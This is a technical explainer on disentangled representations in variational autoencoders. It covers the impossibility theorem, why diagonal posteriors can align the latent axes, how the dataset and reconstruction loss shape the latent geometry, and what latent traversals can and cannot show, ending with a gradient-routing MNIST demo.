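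$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The diagonal latents are independent standard normals too. Squaring and adding them gives $u^2 + v^2 = x^2 + y^2$, and the change of axes doesn't stretch or shrink any area. The joint density therefore keeps its form:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}$$

The right-hand side is the product of two standard normal densities, one for $u$ and one for $v$.

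The decoders differ by the same change of axes. Let $D(x, y)$ be the first model's decoder, which draws a dot at $(x, y)$. The second model's decoder works out the two positions and draws the same dot:

$$D'(u, v) = D\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A dot at $x = 1$ and $y = 0.2$, for example, has diagonal latents of about 0.85 and 0.57, and both decoders produce the same image of it. Since the priors are also identical, the two models generate every image with the same probability. The second decoder is no more complicated, because the first layer of a neural network already multiplies its inputs by a matrix, and that matrix can include the change of axes.

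The models differ only in how the image changes when one latent varies and the other stays fixed. Raising $x$ by one moves the dot one unit to the right. Raising $u$ by one moves it about 0.71 units to the right and 0.71 units up, while raising $v$ moves it right and down. Both diagonal latents are entangled with respect to horizontal and vertical position. Nothing in the images favours $x$ and $y$ as the factors, although most people would choose them.

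### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any set of independent latents has entangled counterparts like these. Let $z$ be a list of two or more latents whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

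$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The second condition means that changing any one of the old latents changes all of the new ones.

For the dot, the change to diagonal axes is one such function. Rotating the axes by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives another, so there are infinitely many. With more latents, the proof uses a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries.

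The proof needs an extra step when the latents are not normally distributed. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that the possible positions fill a square. Rotating the square produces a diamond, and the rotated coordinates no longer have the original distribution. The proof instead replaces each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotates, and converts back. With the diagonal axes used above, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new coordinates are again independent and uniform on the square, and each depends on both of the old ones.

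If a method that learns from images alone finds $x$ and $y$ in the dot images, its latents are entangled with respect to $u$ and $v$, which could have generated the same images. The data are identical whether the true factors are $x$ and $y$ or $u$ and $v$, so any such method must fail in at least one of the two cases.

This proof means that no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to recover the factors for arbitrary data and arbitrary generative models. It covers only priors with independent latents, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others. A method with suitable built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, could still succeed on a narrower class of data. Its biases must lead it to one particular solution, and that solution must be the right one for the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well the biases of existing methods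 work in practice.

The theorem has a precursor in independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent signals from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian signals can be recovered. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is not enough to recover the signals when the mixing can be nonlinear, because many different sets of independent signals could explain the same observations. Locatello and colleagues regard the explicit construction of completely entangled latents as the main new element in their result.

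### How a diagonal posterior can select the axes

VAEs still often align their latents with the factors. The leading explanation starts from a shortcut in the encoder, which outputs a mean and a variance for each latent but no covariances. The covariance matrix of the posterior is therefore diagonal, so the noise in one latent is independent of the noise in the others. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2019), Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius argue that this shortcut breaks the rotational symmetry. They assume that researchers adopted it mainly for convenience, which is why the title includes "by Accident".

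To see how it works, change the data so that the dot varies four times as much horizontally as vertically. One unit of the first latent now moves the dot four pixels, and one unit of the second moves it one pixel. If the dot is round and slightly blurred, a small shift in any direction produces a squared pixel error proportional to the squared distance. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the posterior. The noise in the latents then causes an expected error proportional to

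$$16\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2.$$

The KL term stops the encoder from making both standard deviations tiny. When the posteriors are narrow, the standard deviations affect this term almost entirely through $-\ln(\sigma_1\sigma_2)$, so a given KL value fixes the product $s = \sigma_1\sigma_2$. The error is then smallest, at $8s$, when $\sigma_2 = 4\sigma_1$, so the latent that moves the dot further is encoded more precisely.

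With diagonal latents, one unit of either latent moves the dot $4/\sqrt{2}$ pixels horizontally and $1/\sqrt{2}$ vertically, a squared distance of 8.5. The expected error becomes

$$8.5\left(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\right),$$

which is never less than $17s$. The change of axes leaves the sum of the squared means as it was, so the KL cost is the same, but the error has more than doubled. Rolínek and colleagues work through a similar case with a linear decoder, in which a 45-degree rotation raises the minimum error from 24.5 to 52.4.

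The general argument uses the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix in which each column lists how fast every pixel changes as one latent increases. Two columns are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. In terms of the dot's movement, the columns for the aligned latents are (4, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. The columns for the diagonal latents are (2.83, 0.71) and (2.83, −0.71), which are not orthogonal because their products add up to 7.5.

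Rolínek and colleagues proved that this preference extends beyond two latents. Their proof holds the noise-free reconstructions and the total KL divergence fixed, and lets the posterior variances and the local rotation of the latents vary. The reconstruction error added by the noise, measured on a logarithmic scale, is then smallest only if the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal at every image. PCA also uses orthogonal directions, so a VAE behaves like PCA near each image.

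The proof assumes that every latent is either very precise or unused. This describes trained models fairly well. In tests on five datasets, the KL loss calculated on this assumption stayed within 3 per cent of the true KL loss for at least 90 per cent of training.

A more serious limitation is that a diagonal posterior favors particular axes only if the latents differ in how strongly they affect the image. In the original example, $x$ and $y$ move the dot equally far, so the two columns have the same length and remain orthogonal under any rotation. The minimum error is therefore $2s$ at every angle, and a diagonal posterior gives no reason to prefer $x$ and $y$ to $u$ and $v$.

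Positions in dSprites are spread evenly over a square, which may be enough to distinguish one orientation of the latent axes from another. To produce evenly spread positions from normally distributed latents, a decoder has to move the shape much farther per unit of latent near the middle of the range than near the edges. For a shape halfway up the left edge, a small change in the vertical latent therefore moves it much farther than the same change in the horizontal one.

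The most direct test is to remove the restriction on the encoder. Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose posterior could have any covariance matrix and compared it with a standard one. The table gives their average results on dSprites. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower distance means the Jacobian's columns are closer to orthogonal.

| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
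|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE, diagonal posterior | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

A decoder with random weights had a distance of 1.86, so the two models at the bottom of the table were hardly more orthogonal than chance. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with more orthogonal columns tended to have higher disentanglement scores. The diagonal posterior makes alignment more likely but does not reliably produce it. Even the best model's disentanglement score averaged only 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs.

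### Why Mathieu and colleagues find no preferred axes

Mathieu and colleagues proved that rotating the latents does not change the β-VAE objective if the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. This appears to contradict the argument from diagonal posteriors because the two results make different assumptions about the encoder.

The proof replaces the posterior's mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$ with $R\mu$ and $RSR^T$, where $R$ is a rotation, so the encoder must be able to output the rotated covariance matrix. Suppose the posterior variances are 0.01 and 0.09, with no covariance. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.05 and the covariance has a magnitude of 0.04. An encoder with a full covariance matrix can output this, so its objective is the same for all rotations. A diagonal encoder fits the rotated posterior less well because it can only output zero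 covariance.

Rotating the latent space thus leaves the objective unchanged if the encoder can rotate its covariance to match, but generally not if the covariance must stay diagonal. The exception is a posterior with equal variances in every direction, because rotation doesn't change its covariance. The papers agree on the mathematics. Rolínek and colleagues prove the same invariance for an unrestricted encoder, and Mathieu and colleagues note that a diagonal covariance can let β influence disentanglement indirectly.

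Mathieu and colleagues found that raising β with the standard prior did not improve disentanglement on dSprites, although Higgins and colleagues had reported a large improvement. Mathieu and colleagues got better disentanglement, with little or no loss in reconstruction quality, by using a prior without rotational symmetry. With such a prior, rotated latent axes no longer all give the same value of the training objective, so training can favor some axes over others. But the impossibility theorem still applies if the prior's latents are independent, so whether the selected axes match the factors still depends on the data.

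### Decoders that are not linear

Rolínek and colleagues approximate the decoder near each image by a linear function. Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, argue that this approximation is too crude for real networks. They instead describe the decoder near each image as a linear map followed by a nonlinear function. They show that minimising the error from noise, with the rest of the objective fixed, makes the columns of the linear map orthogonal. The posterior variance of each latent is then inversely proportional to the squared length of its column, as it was for the stretched dot.

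The conclusion applies to more decoders but gives less information about the images. The nonlinear function is applied after the linear map, and Bhowal and colleagues acknowledge that it may not preserve the orthogonality. The conclusion also requires that the latents' effects differ in strength, and they rely on experiments for the claim that factors lie close to the directions of greatest variation.

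Orthogonality is a geometric property, and connecting it with independent factors requires a further argument. Allen gives one in the 2024 post *Disentangling Disentanglement*. If the columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal, each latent moves the image in its own direction, and the probability density of the decoded images splits into a product with one term per latent. The 2024 version used an approximation to link the diagonal posterior to orthogonality.

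Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaced the approximation with an exact identity. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the posterior for an image $x$ is unrestricted, the objective is highest when

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\tau^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[J^T J - (x - D(z))^T H\right].$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian, $H$ contains its second derivatives, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise in the decoder's distribution. The entries of $J^TJ$ are the dot products of pairs of $J$'s columns, so $J^TJ$ is diagonal exactly when those columns are orthogonal. A diagonal $\Sigma$ can satisfy the equation only if the right-hand side is also diagonal, so training favours decoders that make it diagonal.

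The equation does not guarantee that the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal. It constrains an average over the posterior, so the columns need not be orthogonal at any particular point. The Jacobian term and the curvature term could also have off-diagonal entries that cancel. And the constraint does not apply in regions of latent space that the posteriors do not cover. Allen suggests that these gaps may be why disentanglement in VAEs is so inconsistent.

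β also affects the last gap, because raising it widens the posteriors and so extends the constraint to more of the latent space. In results averaged over five runs on dSprites, Allen found that disentanglement and the diagonality of the derivative terms both broadly rose with β when the posterior covariance was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it was full. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training produced both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement, so blurring may be necessary only early in training.

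Allen defines disentanglement as a property of the distribution of decoded images. The distribution must factorise into independent one-dimensional distributions, each controlled by one latent. For smooth decoders, this is equivalent to two conditions:

- The directions in latent space that the decoder turns into perpendicular changes of the image must lie along the latent axes.
- The strength of each latent's effect on the image must not depend on the other latents.

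The dSprites factors do not fully meet the second condition, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one.

The latents recover the independent components of the data, up to order and sign, if the data-generating process and the trained decoder each meet both conditions and their distributions match exactly. The proof again excludes ties. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the conditions restrict both the data and the model.

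The result depends on what counts as a true factor. Suppose that a programmer generates the stretched dot data from two independent, normally distributed settings, each of which moves the dot diagonally. A linear VAE with a diagonal posterior would return horizontal and vertical position, the long and short axes of the cloud of dots. Allen does not consider this a failure, because the programmer's choice of settings cannot be determined from the images. But someone who wanted those settings would not recover them, and this is the problem that the theorem of Locatello and colleagues describes.

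### How much of the match comes from the dataset

In all these arguments, a latent's effect means how much it changes the pixels, so the outcome depends on the dataset and the reconstruction loss. Michlo, Klein and James claimed in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2023) that these two are the main causes of disentanglement in VAEs. They start from Burgess and colleagues' point that overlapping posteriors favour similar codes for images that look alike. The usual losses compare images pixel by pixel, so training arranges images in the latent space by pixel distance.

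In the standard benchmarks, the pixel distance between images happens to grow with the difference in their factor values. A shape in dSprites overlaps most with copies of itself one step away and less with copies further off. Michlo and colleagues measured the average pixel distance between images along each factor and found this pattern in several benchmarks. It was weaker in Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars, on which models generally do worse.

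They then built XYSquares, a dataset without any such agreement. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square on a grid with eight positions in each direction. The six coordinates give $8^6$, or 262,144, images. The squares are eight pixels wide and the grid positions are eight pixels apart, so a square never overlaps its previous position when it moves. Moving a square by one step or by seven switches off 64 pixels of its colour and switches on 64 others. A person can easily name the six factors, but pixel distance does not reveal the order of the positions.

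The β-VAE scored very poorly on this dataset, even at its best settings. So did Ada-GVAE, which is partly supervised with pairs of images that share factors. Changing a single latent had no effect that obviously matched a factor. When Michlo and colleagues reduced the grid spacing from eight pixels towards one, so that neighbouring squares overlapped, the scores rose.

In another experiment, they kept the original images but added a second reconstruction error to the loss, computed after blurring both the original and the reconstruction with a filter 63 pixels wide. Blurred squares overlap even when they are far apart, and the overlap shrinks with distance. With this loss, both models disentangled the dataset much better.

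These experiments are good evidence that a VAE needs pixel distances that reflect the factors to disentangle them, but they don't support the claim that disentanglement doesn't depend on the choice of algorithm. As Michlo and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the latents leaves all distances between codes unchanged, so distances can order the positions without fixing the direction of the axes. Rolínek and colleagues trained full-covariance models on the same dSprites images, and these models lost most of their disentanglement. A reasonable reading is that the dataset and the loss determine the geometry, and the diagonal posterior then aligns the axes with that geometry's directions where they are distinct.

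The blurred loss also worked because its designers already had the factors in mind. Michlo and colleagues point out that the list of factors is itself a choice. A researcher may describe colour by red, green and blue content or by hue, saturation and brightness, and the same latents would match one description but not the other.

### Assumptions that can fix the axes

Recent work adds information or assumptions that exclude the rotated solutions. For example, *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of known actions. These actions are experiments on a physical object whose properties stay fixed while the experimenter chooses what to measure. The force of gravity on the object depends only on its mass $m$, and the force from a fixed electric field depends only on its charge $q$. A model must predict the outcome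 of each experiment using as few latents as possible.

Latents equal to mass and charge satisfy this requirement. The pair $m$ and $m + q$ does not, because predicting the electric force would take both latents, even though a single latent for charge would be enough. Similarly, if one measurement reveals only the dot's horizontal position and another only its vertical position, the requirement rules out the diagonal latents, because predicting either measurement would take both.

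Muñoz-Gil and colleagues proved that latents shared by several experiments must separate from the rest in any minimal representation. The guarantee depends on which experiments are available. Suppose the experimenter can measure gravity alone, or gravity and the electric force together, but never the electric force alone. The mass $m$ still separates, but the second latent can be $m + q$ just as well as the charge $q$. Even a separated latent may encode a transformed version of its factor, such as $m^2$ instead of $m$.

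The VAIR model has two encoders. One receives the observation and outputs the means of the latents. The other receives only the action and outputs their variances, so training can fill a latent with noise for every action that does not require that latent. In an artificial test with four factors, one action depended on factors 1 and 2 and the other on factors 2, 3 and 4. VAIR isolated the shared factor 2 almost completely. One latent encoded mainly factor 1 with a trace of factor 2, and factors 3 and 4 remained entangled.

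In a simulated physics experiment, the actions were a collision and switching on an electric field. VAIR learned mass and the charge-to-mass ratio, because a particle's path in an electric field depends on that ratio. Adding a strong magnetic field made both outcomes depend on both properties, and the latents mixed the two. The theorem applies to minimal representations, but Muñoz-Gil and colleagues have only a heuristic argument and these simulations to show that VAIR learns one.

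A second approach needs no actions or labels but assumes that the density of the factors jumps at certain values of each factor, whatever the values of the others. This assumption comes from a 2024 theorem about quantised factors, which are continuous factors divided into a few ranges. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turned the theorem into a training penalty called Cliff.

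Suppose that dots are twice as common just to the right of the centre line as just to the left. The density then has a cliff, or sudden change, along the line $x = 0$. In a plot with $x$ and $y$ as axes, the cliff runs parallel to the $y$ axis and produces a sharp step in the distribution of $x$ alone. In a plot of $u$ against $v$, it runs diagonally, and the separate distributions of $u$ and $v$ change only gradually. A smooth, invertible transformation can bend the cliff but not remove it, so a model can be trained to find latents that make all the cliffs straight and parallel to the axes.

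If the factors have enough of these cliffs to form a grid, such latents show which cell of the grid each image belongs to, although the order and direction of the axes remain arbitrary. They do not determine the exact values within a cell, but in exchange the method allows the factors to be correlated. The method does not work on the original dot example, because a normal density has no cliffs.

Cliff adds a loss term that rewards steep steps in the distribution of each latent and another that keeps those steps in the same place whatever values the other latents take. A third term stops the latents from collapsing to a few values. Barin Pacela and colleagues tested Cliff on images of two balls whose coordinates had distributions with suitable jumps. The recovered and true coordinates had an average correlation of 71 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the strongest rival method.

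On 3D Shapes, where the assumption is not clearly met, adding Cliff to a β-VAE raised Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score from about 70 to 80 per cent. Barin Pacela and colleagues chose the settings and random seeds using the same score, which requires knowing the true factors. The comparison shows that the penalty can lead to better latents, but someone without labels would still need another way to find the good model among the runs.

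## What decoded images can and cannot show

*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) states the usual rule for judging a latent traversal, which is that disentanglement is good if changing one latent affects only one meaningful factor, and the factors are still entangled if it affects several. Seeing several factors change is fairly strong evidence of entanglement, but seeing only one change is much weaker evidence of disentanglement, because the images cover a tiny part of the latent space and involve the encoder only at the starting point.

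### Making a latent traversal

A researcher has a VAE with ten latents, trained on dSprites, and an image of a small tilted heart near the top right corner. The researcher makes a latent traversal from this image as follows.

1. Encode the image and keep the mean of each latent, which gives ten numbers.
2. Replace the value of one latent with −3 and leave the other nine unchanged.
3. Decode the ten numbers into an image.
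4. Do the same with −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.
5. Lay out the seven images in a row.

The range from −3 to 3, which Higgins and colleagues used, covers three standard deviations on either side of the prior's mean and contains about 99.7 per cent of draws from a standard Gaussian. Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, swept each latent from −2 to 2. Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025), in *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, made some rows of images from a photograph and others from a code in which every latent was zero.

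Repeating the procedure for all ten latents gives 70 images. Decoding every combination of the same seven values would give $7^{10}$, or about 282 million. The codes of the 70 images lie on ten straight lines that all pass through the code of one heart.

### Five claims about one row

Suppose that one of these rows shows the heart sliding from left to right. A viewer might conclude any of the following:

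- The images are realistic.
- They change smoothly.
- Only one factor changes.
- The same factor changes from every starting image.
- The encoder reads the latent the same way. If the decoder draws an image with the latent at 2, encoding that image gives about 2 again, and the other latents keep their values.

Plausible decoded images support only the claims about realism and smoothness, and both claims describe the decoder. Smoothness is easy to achieve because a decoder is normally a continuous function, so small enough steps in a latent always produce small changes in the image. But the steps in an ordinary traversal can be large enough for the image to change abruptly. Watters and colleagues found that a VAE with a standard decoder learned a discontinuous code for small coloured circles, because a small circle hardly overlaps a shifted copy of itself.

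A row of decoded images can be realistic and smooth even when its latent mixes factors, as the diagonal latents for the dot do. To judge whether only one factor changes, the viewer has to compare the contents of the images. The answer holds only for that row, so other starting images need their own rows. Decoded images alone also cannot show how the encoder assigns values to a latent, because finding out requires encoding the images again.

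The rotation latents that Higgins and colleagues found on dSprites, which resembled the sine and cosine of the angle, show how these claims can come apart. Suppose that two latents encode a heart's angle $\theta$ as

$$z_1 = 1.5\cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = 1.5\sin\theta.$$

The codes of real images then lie on a circle of radius 1.5. Suppose also that the decoder uses only the direction of the point $(z_1, z_2)$ from the centre.

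For a heart at 90 degrees, $z_1$ is 0 and $z_2$ is 1.5. Sweeping $z_1$ from −3 to 3 turns the heart smoothly from 153 degrees to 27. For a heart at 0 degrees, $z_1$ is 1.5 and $z_2$ is 0. In the same sweep, this heart stays at 180 degrees for every negative value of $z_1$, then flips to 0 degrees for every positive one. Both sweeps change only the rotation, but someone who had seen just the first would not predict the flip in the second.

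The encoder also doesn't map the decoded image back to the latents that produced it. In the smooth row, setting $z_1$ to 1.5 gives the point (1.5, 1.5), which the decoder draws as a heart at 45 degrees. The encoder maps a heart at 45 degrees to about (1.06, 1.06), so it recovers neither the value the researcher set for $z_1$ nor the value at which the other latent was supposed to stay fixed.

In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) describe more generally how changing one latent can move a code out of the region where the encoder puts real images. Decoding the code and encoding the result tends to bring it back, but other latents may change in the process. They too give a periodic factor spread over two latents as an example.

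Ordinary training does not prevent such disagreements. The encoder learns only from images in the dataset, so the objective does not control how it encodes images that the decoder generates. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) showed that an ordinary VAE does not reliably encode its own samples back to the latents that produced them. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the picture gradually drifted from the original.

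### How a good-looking row can mislead

Decoded images most often mislead when the latent is entangled but the decoder is good. Higgins and colleagues compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE on the CelebA photographs. In the ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed expression, gender and whether the person wore glasses. The latent for expression also changed hairstyle, skin colour and identity. Every image produced by varying one of these latents can still be a believable face, because an unsmiling man with glasses who looks left is as realistic as a smiling woman who looks right. In the β-VAE, head rotation, expression and hairstyle each had their own latent.

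The chairs gave a similar result. One latent of the ordinary VAE mixed the chair's width, its leg style and the direction it faced, while the β-VAE separated all three. The β-VAE also generated an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination that does not appear in the dataset. This novelty is a better sign than realism, but a viewer has to know what is in the dataset to recognize it.

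Entangled models often have the sharpest reconstructions, so someone who chooses the model with the most convincing images may pick the more entangled one. A latent's effect can also be too faint to see. Watters and colleagues give the example of a latent that moves an object and also makes it slightly brighter. A viewer following the movement can easily miss the change in brightness.

#### Starting images, rows and ranges

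A traversal shows the latent space around a single point, and Watters and colleagues warn that comparing traversals from several points takes a lot of time. They prefer a plot that requires images with known factor values. They encode images from a grid of these values, such as evenly spaced horizontal and vertical positions, and plot where the grid lands in the latent space. The grid stays straight and upright if the code is disentangled, but may twist or fold if it is entangled. The plot covers the full range of both factors, but it can only show two at a time.

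Researchers also choose which traversal rows to print. In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, Vemishetty and Arora (2025) trained several VAEs on 1.4 million images of squares, circles and triangles that varied in shape, size and position. They present "some of the more meaningful traversals" they could find across all the models. In some of these rows nothing changes, and in others several factors change. They report that the models reconstructed the data well but did not achieve full disentanglement. Less candid researchers could print only the clean rows. Suppose that one row in ten looks clean by luck. Someone who trains seven models with eight latents each has 56 rows to choose from and can expect five or six clean ones, which is enough for a figure.

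Leaving out the rows for latents that encode nothing is harmless, as when Watters and colleagues print only eight of their ten latents. But a reader can check that the missing latents encode nothing only if the paper reports how much information they carry.

The range over which a latent is varied also affects what the decoded images show. Vemishetty and Arora dropped the usual range of −3 to 3 because some of their latents varied much less than the prior. For a latent with a standard deviation of 0.2, a setting of 3 is 15 standard deviations from the mean. They instead took the latent's smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images and multiplied both by 1.5. A range that is too narrow can hide changes. If a latent changes only position between −1 and 1 but also changes size beyond that, a row of images that stops at 1 makes the latent appear to control only position.

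#### Factors that nobody looks for

A traversal row shows what one latent changes, so it cannot show a factor that the model has failed to encode. Kim and Mnih print the traversals of a β-VAE that was trained on dSprites and uses only three latents, for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. The model does not encode rotation, yet it scores 100 per cent on the metric of Higgins and colleagues. Someone who looked only at the three rows would see three latents that each control one factor. The loss of rotation becomes visible when one compares several original images with their reconstructions, which Kim and Mnih print above the traversals.

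Shape is another factor that is easy to overlook in dSprites. In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) point out that shape hardly changes in any of the traversals in the original β-VAE paper, and that Higgins and colleagues left shape out when they computed their metric. When Fil and colleagues repeated the experiment with β at 4, the median score was 95 per cent without shape and 77 per cent with it.

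Both cases come from a dataset with a complete list of factors. Photographs have no such list, so a viewer can notice that a factor is missing only if they think to look for it. On the CelebA face photographs, a rival method, InfoGAN, found a factor for sunglasses, which the β-VAE did not cleanly separate. A viewer could not have discovered this from the β-VAE's rows of decoded images for expression or hairstyle.

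#### Names supplied by the viewer

Researchers name a model's latents themselves. Watters and colleagues say they labelled their rows by visual inspection, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues say they identified their latents after training. People are good at finding a word for a change in the images, but the word can make the latent seem simpler than it is.

Higgins and colleagues present a CelebA latent that turns an elderly man into a younger woman as a discovered factor, which they call "age/gender". Yet when the ordinary VAE changed gender along with head direction, they counted this as entanglement. Treating the two cases differently may be reasonable if age and gender are correlated in the photographs, but the distinction comes from the viewer's idea of which attributes belong together. A single row of decoded images from an elderly man to a young woman is consistent with a latent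 for age, a latent for gender or a latent for both.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues use names more fairly. Their modified FactorVAE describes a material's appearance with six latents, which they named for lightness (one), gloss (one), hue (two) and the direction of the light (two). They showed rows of decoded images from a neutral grey material and from a photographed object, and also computed several metrics on separate test images. On Kim and Mnih's metric, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary FactorVAE. This supports their claim that the changes to FactorVAE helped. It also shows that a model can produce six tidy rows with convincing names while falling short of perfect disentanglement, although the labels in the test data may not match the six latents exactly.

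People can test a name for a latent by using it to predict images they have not yet seen. Researchers have run such a test with human participants.

### The case for looking

Traversals are still useful. On dSprites, they led Higgins and colleagues to much the same values of β as their metric did. Traversals also agreed with the metrics in *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021). Encoders trained on several tasks at once had the best scores, and in their traversals the properties of the object changed fairly independently. In the 3D Shapes traversals for an encoder trained on a single task, only the colour of the wall changed. An encoder with random weights, included as a control, gave the least informative traversals, which shows that traversals depend on what the encoder has learned.

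Agreement between visual judgments and the metric is limited evidence. People who judge dSprites by eye know the factors in advance, and they may overlook the same things as the metric, as happened with shape.

Fil and colleagues judged from the traversals that their models had generally learned only two of the five latents well, and that even those two might be entangled, although the models had almost perfect scores on the metric of Higgins and colleagues. Their visual judgment may well have been right, since that metric can give a perfect score to a model that ignores rotation.

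Fil and colleagues included the original β-VAE traversals in the same comparison. Higgins and colleagues had called that representation good, though not perfect. Fil and colleagues, looking at a reprint of the same images, placed it among models with quite low disentanglement. The two groups of specialists disagreed even though every factor in the dataset is known.

Kim and Mnih object to using traversals to compare algorithms, though they accept that traversals can show when a model has failed to disentangle. A reliable comparison would require someone to inspect many rows, from several starting images, random seeds and points in training, which they consider too slow and too subjective. Comparing two algorithms with ten seeds, ten latents and five starting images means looking at 1,000 rows, for just one setting of each algorithm and one point in training. The differences between good algorithms,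 such as FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites, are also probably too small to see in the images.

### Why refuting is easier than confirming

The claim that a latent controls only one factor covers every starting image and every value of the latent, so one clear exception refutes it. Barin Pacela and colleagues reason this way about their traversals on 3D Shapes. Although only the viewing angle changes in one row, as they wanted, several properties change in another, and they conclude from this that the representation is not yet disentangled.

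A latent that behaves well on real data can still produce a row of broken or mixed-up images if the sweep enters a part of the latent space that the encoder never uses. *LDC-VAE* (2021) compares codes drawn from the prior with codes of real MNIST images and finds that some prior samples fall in regions where the decoder has had no training.

The viewer may also have the wrong factors in mind. If position counts as a single factor, a latent that moves a shape diagonally doesn't mix factors, but it may seem to for a viewer who expects separate horizontal and vertical latents. Watters and colleagues accept a rotation of the axes within position, but not a rotation that mixes position with colour.

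A row of decoded images in which one latent changes several properties is convincing evidence of entanglement if the sweep stays within the range that the encoder uses, the codes resemble those of real images, and people agree that the properties are separate factors. The CelebA latent that turned the head and also added glasses is a good candidate for such evidence. Repeating the sweep from two or three other faces would settle most remaining doubts.

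Confirmation takes far more work. Suppose that a latent misbehaves for a proportion $p$ of starting images. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones all give clean rows is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If varying a latent fails to produce a clean row of decoded images for 45 per cent of starting images, five randomly chosen starting images will still all give clean rows about 5 per cent of the time. Five clean rows therefore rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 clean rows per latent, or 590 for a model with ten latents.

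Even this calculation rests on two favorable assumptions, that the researcher picked the starting images at random and that the viewer spots every unwanted change. It also doesn't cover how the encoder infers the latent from an image, or factors that the model never encoded. Images can refute a claim of disentanglement more easily than they can confirm it, but only when the researcher makes the traversal carefully.

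### A VAE with one slider per digit

Many of the same questions apply to an online demonstration of a technique called gradient routing. It lets visitors control a VAE trained on MNIST by moving ten sliders, one for each latent. Each latent corresponds to one digit. Raising the slider for 5 makes the decoded image look more like a 5. Visitors can also load a random MNIST image and see how the encoder sets the sliders.

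The loss is the ordinary VAE loss, with no term for the labels. The labels instead affect the gradients, which determine how the network's weights are adjusted. When the model processes a picture of a 5, the training code blocks the gradient through every latent except the one reserved for 5. The decoder still receives all ten values, but the reconstruction error can change the encoder only through that one latent. Over many images, each latent specialises in its own digit.

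The procedure doesn't ensure that a larger value means more of a digit, and some training runs represented 5 with a negative number. The developer therefore added a function that sets negative values to zero, only so that all the sliders would run in the same direction. They also trained the model a few times to get one that worked well enough to show, and describe the reconstructions as not very good.

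A visitor who moves the sliders is doing an interactive latent traversal. This shows that the decoder draws the expected digit from the codes the visitor tries. It has an advantage over a printed figure because visitors can choose the starting point and range and look for failures. But the model is hand-picked, and moving the sliders doesn't show how the encoder treats new images.

The developer also tested the encoder by taking the latent with the largest value as the model's guess at the digit. The guess was correct for 92.58 per cent of images, compared with about 10 per cent for random guessing. This supports the claim that the encoder and decoder use the latents in the same way; the sliders alone are not evidence for this. The latents were assigned to digits before training, so the test checks a prediction rather than a name chosen afterwards.

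The encoder gets about one image in thirteen wrong. Its accuracy depends only on which latent is largest, so the other nine could carry information too. The accuracy also doesn't show that a slider has the same effect whatever the positions of the others.

The ten latents are not disentangled in the usual sense either, because digit class is a single factor but occupies all ten. Slant, thickness and every other feature of the handwriting have to share those latents, so the latent for 5 may encode both that the image is a 5 and something about how the writer drew it. The model is still fairly interpretable, because a person can usually say correctly what changing each latent does.

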